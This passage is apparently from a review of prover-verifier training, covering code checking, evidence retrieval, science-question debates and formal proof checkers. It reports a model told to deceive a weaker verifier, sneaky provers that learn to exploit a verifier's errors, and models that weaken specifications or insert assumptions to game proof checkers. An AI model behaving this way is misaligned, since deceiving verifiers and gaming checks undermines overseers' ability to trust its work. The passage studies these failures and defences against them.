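The larger experiment used problems from APPS, a collection of Python challenges with human-written solutions and test cases. For each problem, Hammond and Adam-Day took two solutions and had GPT-4o-mini plant a subtle bug in one. The median change was seven characters. GPT-4o-mini was also the verifier, which had to decide whether a program met its description. The prover was a larger model, GPT-4o.

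Both models trained over eight rounds. As in the original study, each round started from fresh copies of the models and used the data from all earlier rounds. The training method was simpler than reinforcement learning because the models imitated past conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Every arrangement did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, and the two best, questioning and cross-examination, improved accuracy by about 11%.

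Part of that advantage may come from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone started out accepting few programs, and training only on conversations that ended in a right verdict made it accept even fewer. To correct this, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true label. The lone verifier then became much more accurate, while the accuracy of the arrangements with provers changed only a little on average.

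Their other measure, which is closer to soundness, is the number of test cases that the verifier got wrong in all ten runs. Most arrangements had clearly fewer of these cases than the lone verifier, and the fix lowered the number for all of them. A majority vote over repeated runs can correct an occasional error but not one that the verifier makes every time, and a prover could learn to exploit such an error.

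The prover in this experiment argues about code that it did not write. The results therefore show that a weaker model can learn to use a stronger model's arguments, but not whether training makes a model write code that is easier to check. The experiment had no human participants.

### A searcher that needs its evidence accepted

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, applied a related idea to answering questions from Wikipedia. A searcher collects passages, and a generator reads them and either answers or declines because the evidence is too thin. The generator thus acts as the verifier of the searcher's work. The rewards are:

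| Evidence | Generator's response | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Declines | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Answers | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Declines | 0 | 1 |

The searcher's reward resembles the helpful prover's, since the searcher has to be right and also win acceptance. But the two sides do not differ in ability, because one network of 7 or 8 billion parameters plays both roles. The method also needs labelled answers. It counts evidence as sufficient if a passage contains the text of the known answer, so if the answer is a year, any passage that mentions that year will pass.

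Across seven sets of questions, the trained system matched the known answer 42.3% of the time with one underlying model and 47.2% with another, compared with 40.3% and 45.6% for the best competing methods. When Park and colleagues rewarded the searcher only for sufficient evidence, whether or not the generator accepted it, the second model's average fell by 2.2 points. This modestly supports including the generator's acceptance in the reward. They also found that separate added parameters for the two roles eventually beat shared ones, which fits the suspicion that the original helpful prover lost accuracy by sharing a network with the sneaky one.

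The paper includes a helpful and a sneaky searcher, but only in a mathematical analysis. The sneaky searcher supplies evidence that is sufficient but so cluttered that the generator wrongly declines to answer, so it attacks completeness rather than soundness, which a sneaky prover attacks. In the original game, a verifier can reject a clumsy correct solution without harm because the helpful prover can learn to write a better one. Wikipedia passages don't improve in this way, so a generator that accepts only tidy evidence will refuse many questions it could have answered.

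Park and colleagues analyse this as a game in which the generator first sets a limit, from 0 to 1, on how hard the evidence it accepts can be. Let α be the weight of insufficient evidence in training, γ the weight of the sneaky searcher's evidence, and c the chance that the generator answers correctly from the hardest evidence. Raising the limit steadily lowers the reward, because the generator accepts more insufficient evidence. The reward rises only when the limit reaches 1, because the sneaky searcher always supplies the hardest evidence. The best limit is therefore 0 if α is greater than γc, and 1 if it is smaller. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.4, a generator with c = 0.5 accepts only the easiest evidence, and one with c = 0.9 accepts everything, including all the insufficient evidence.

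Neither extreme is very useful as a check, so the simplified game is a poor guide to how strict a reader should be. In the actual training, Park and colleagues used a substitute for the sneaky searcher that took less compute, and added three distracting passages to already sufficient evidence. Without those passages, the second model's average fell by 2.6 points.

### Defending wrong answers to science questions

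Zhang and colleagues tested a prover and a verifier without training either one. The prover answers a question and lists claims that support its answer. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest part, and the prover can respond with more support or a different answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the prover kept its first answer and the verifier accepted it.

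| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (66.9%) | 7 of 47 (14.9%) |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54.2%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57.4%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25.0%) | 134 of 417 (32.1%) |
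| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73.5%) | 110 of 298 (36.9%) |

On GPQA, acceptance by the two smaller verifiers in the first two rows was a useful sign that an answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at a slightly higher rate than right ones. Of the 158 answers it accepted, 24 (about 15%) were right, compared with 20% of Sonnet's final answers overall. The difference might be chance, but acceptance wasn't a reason to trust an answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may lack the knowledge to check difficult claims and so challenge only those it partly understands. The last pair did much better, but its verifier was a leading model from another company, so the result is poor evidence about weak verifiers. That verifier still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

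Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception on GPQA. They gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one to Haiku, which wasn't told about the instruction. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

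Those rates are lower than the 14.9% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because they cover different sets of questions. Honest mistakes happen on questions that Sonnet finds hard, and Haiku probably finds them hard too. The deception test covered all 198 questions, and on the easier ones Haiku may have known enough to reject a wrong answer whatever Sonnet wrote. The figures of 6% and 9% may therefore understate the danger on the questions where a reader most needs help.

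These results may also understate what training could do. Sonnet was only told to deceive, while the sneaky provers in the original study learned over thousands of training steps what their verifier would accept. The test had no human checkers, so it doesn't show whether a person would have caught the 30 answers Haiku accepted.

### Proofs with no final answer to match

A grading program can check a grade-school arithmetic answer by comparing the final number with a label. Harder mathematics may ask for a proof, which has no final number to compare, so a person or program has to judge whether every step is right.

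For problems without trusted answers, Kirchner and colleagues suggest using signals such as whether several attempts agree or how convincing a solution is. But in their own experiment with iterative Goodharting, rewarding convincingness alone made the prover's accuracy collapse.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a DeepSeek model learned to write proofs that a trained verifier checked. The training alternates between improving the verifier and using it to improve the proofs, somewhat like the rounds of the original study. A further check, called meta-verification, looks for flaws the verifier made up. To get labels for harder proofs without human annotators, the developers use more computation to verify them. This makes the labels more reliable if the verifier's mistakes vary between readings, but a mistake it makes on every reading will still end up in the labels.

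A single model writes the proofs and checks them, so the verifier is no weaker than the prover. The stated aim is a system that can verify its own work. The original study found that training with a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate provers whose solutions were hard to check. Something other than the verifier's size may have caused that, and a model trained on proofs might write them clearly anyway. But this training has no small verifier whose limits would force the model to spell out its steps, and none of the paper's four listed contributions concerns whether people can follow the proofs. The model does well on competition mathematics, which is evidence that trained proof verifiers can raise accuracy on hard problems.

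*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyzes in theory how a verifier that checks each step can help a weak model. It assumes that the model has at least a small chance of getting the next step right. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model has a 20% chance of getting each one right. Alone, the model would write a correct solution about once in ten million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model can try each one up to 20 times, it finishes correctly about 89% of the time.

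A verifier does much more damage by accepting wrong steps than by rejecting right ones. Suppose a model tries 1,000 steps and 200 are right. If the verifier accepts all the right steps and 1% of the wrong ones, it lets through 8 wrong steps, so about 4% of accepted steps are wrong. Over ten steps, about a third of the finished solutions contain an error. If it instead rejects half of all right steps, doubling the number of tries almost makes up for it. Balcan and colleagues therefore let the designer limit the number of wrongly accepted steps and then minimise the total number of mistakes. They show that for some kinds of verifier, allowing one more wrongly accepted step can prevent arbitrarily many wrong rejections, so requiring perfect soundness can cause far more right steps to be rejected.

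Their verifier has to learn while the model responds to it, because the steps it receives depend on those it has already accepted. It also needs better labels than the original study used. An expert has to point out the first wrong step in each attempt, or supply every correct solution to each training problem in advance. The second option works only if each problem has few correct solutions. This is hard to satisfy in ordinary mathematics, where people can write the same proof in many ways. Because the weak model never changes, its steps become more reliable but no easier to read.

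### When a program checks the proof

In formal mathematics and some kinds of programming, an ordinary computer program can check every step, so nobody needs to label answers. Zhang and colleagues describe one version of this approach, the self-proving models of Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024). A fixed, hand-written verifier queries the trained model about each answer and must be sound against every possible prover.

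Such a checker needs little ability. Suppose, for example, that a model claims the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and gives the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 as proof. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The checker doesn't have to find the divisor itself, and no prover can get it to accept a wrong one.

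Checkers like this also exist for software. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 3 billion parameters to write Rust programs together with proofs that they meet a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Verus, the tool that checks the proofs, is sound, meaning it accepts a program only if the program meets its specification for every input. It is also incomplete, meaning it may reject a correct program, so Wilf and colleagues trained the model only on accepted programs and never penalised it for a rejection.

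The researchers could also make new problems, because a reliable checker removes the need for known answers. A model wrote new specifications, aiming for a chosen level of difficulty, and the solver trained on whatever it could prove. On 78 problems not used in training, the solver's first attempt succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 11% after the same training without the new problems.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used the checker's reports to reward larger models, with up to 35 billion parameters. A model learns little from pass or fail when almost every attempt fails, so they rewarded the fraction of required facts that a program proves. The checker's soundness didn't stop cheating, because it guarantees only that the program meets the specification the checker is given. A model can weaken that specification, or insert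 an instruction to assume the fact it was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues added an audit that compares the specification with the original and looks for such assumptions.

Suppose the program has to guarantee three facts about its result and two about safety, such as never reading past the end of a list. The scheme counts facts about the result twice as much as facts about safety.

| Submission | Fraction proved | Score |
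|---|---|---|
| Proves two of the three results and both safety facts | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Weakens the third requirement until the checker accepts | 1 | 0 |
| Tells the checker to assume the third fact | 1 | −2 |
| Proves everything honestly | 1 | 3 |

The reward ranks an honest partial proof above a dishonest complete one. On unseen problems from DafnyBench, a set of verified programs, training with this reward raised the share of successful programs from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward.

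### What a person still has to read

Proof checkers are the extreme case of a weak verifier because they are simple programs that can't solve the problems. A model that satisfies them is checkable in a very strong sense, but its work need not be legible to people. The original study was motivated by the hope that writing for a small language model, which reads ordinary prose as people do, would also help people. A proof checker reads formal statements that may take a specialist a long time to follow, and its verdict doesn't reward short or clear proofs.

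A person may not need to read the proof, though. For the first section's sorting program that nobody can follow, a reviewer could leave the code to the checker and read only the specification. She has to read it carefully, because if it requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about mathematics, where the formal theorem may not match the claim made in words.

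Specifications can also be long. Ma and colleagues report a median length of 117 lines in SWE-Proof, a set of problems based on real changes to Python projects. Their trained model proved every unseen program in this set. In a separate test, it also had to write the actual change to the project, and its change passed the project's hidden tests for 72.5% of the problems. The two figures come from different tasks, but they are consistent with the worry that a proof about a simplified version of the software can leave out something that matters in the real one.

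People can also make mistakes in checks that would be trivial for a program. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone checking the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. She can redo the whole multiplication, which is an exact test if she makes no slips. Or she can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of numbers and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. She can do this second check five times with the same effort as redoing the multiplication once.

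| Method | Highest chance of accepting a wrong product | Lowest chance of accepting a right product |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five short random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

If she wants to accept a wrong product less than 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time, only the short checks meet both targets. This result depends on how hard each task is for her. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, she accepts a wrong product 3.4% of the time and a right one 96.6% of the time, so that method meets both targets too. The reliability figures are assumptions chosen for the example, and nobody has measured them with real checkers.
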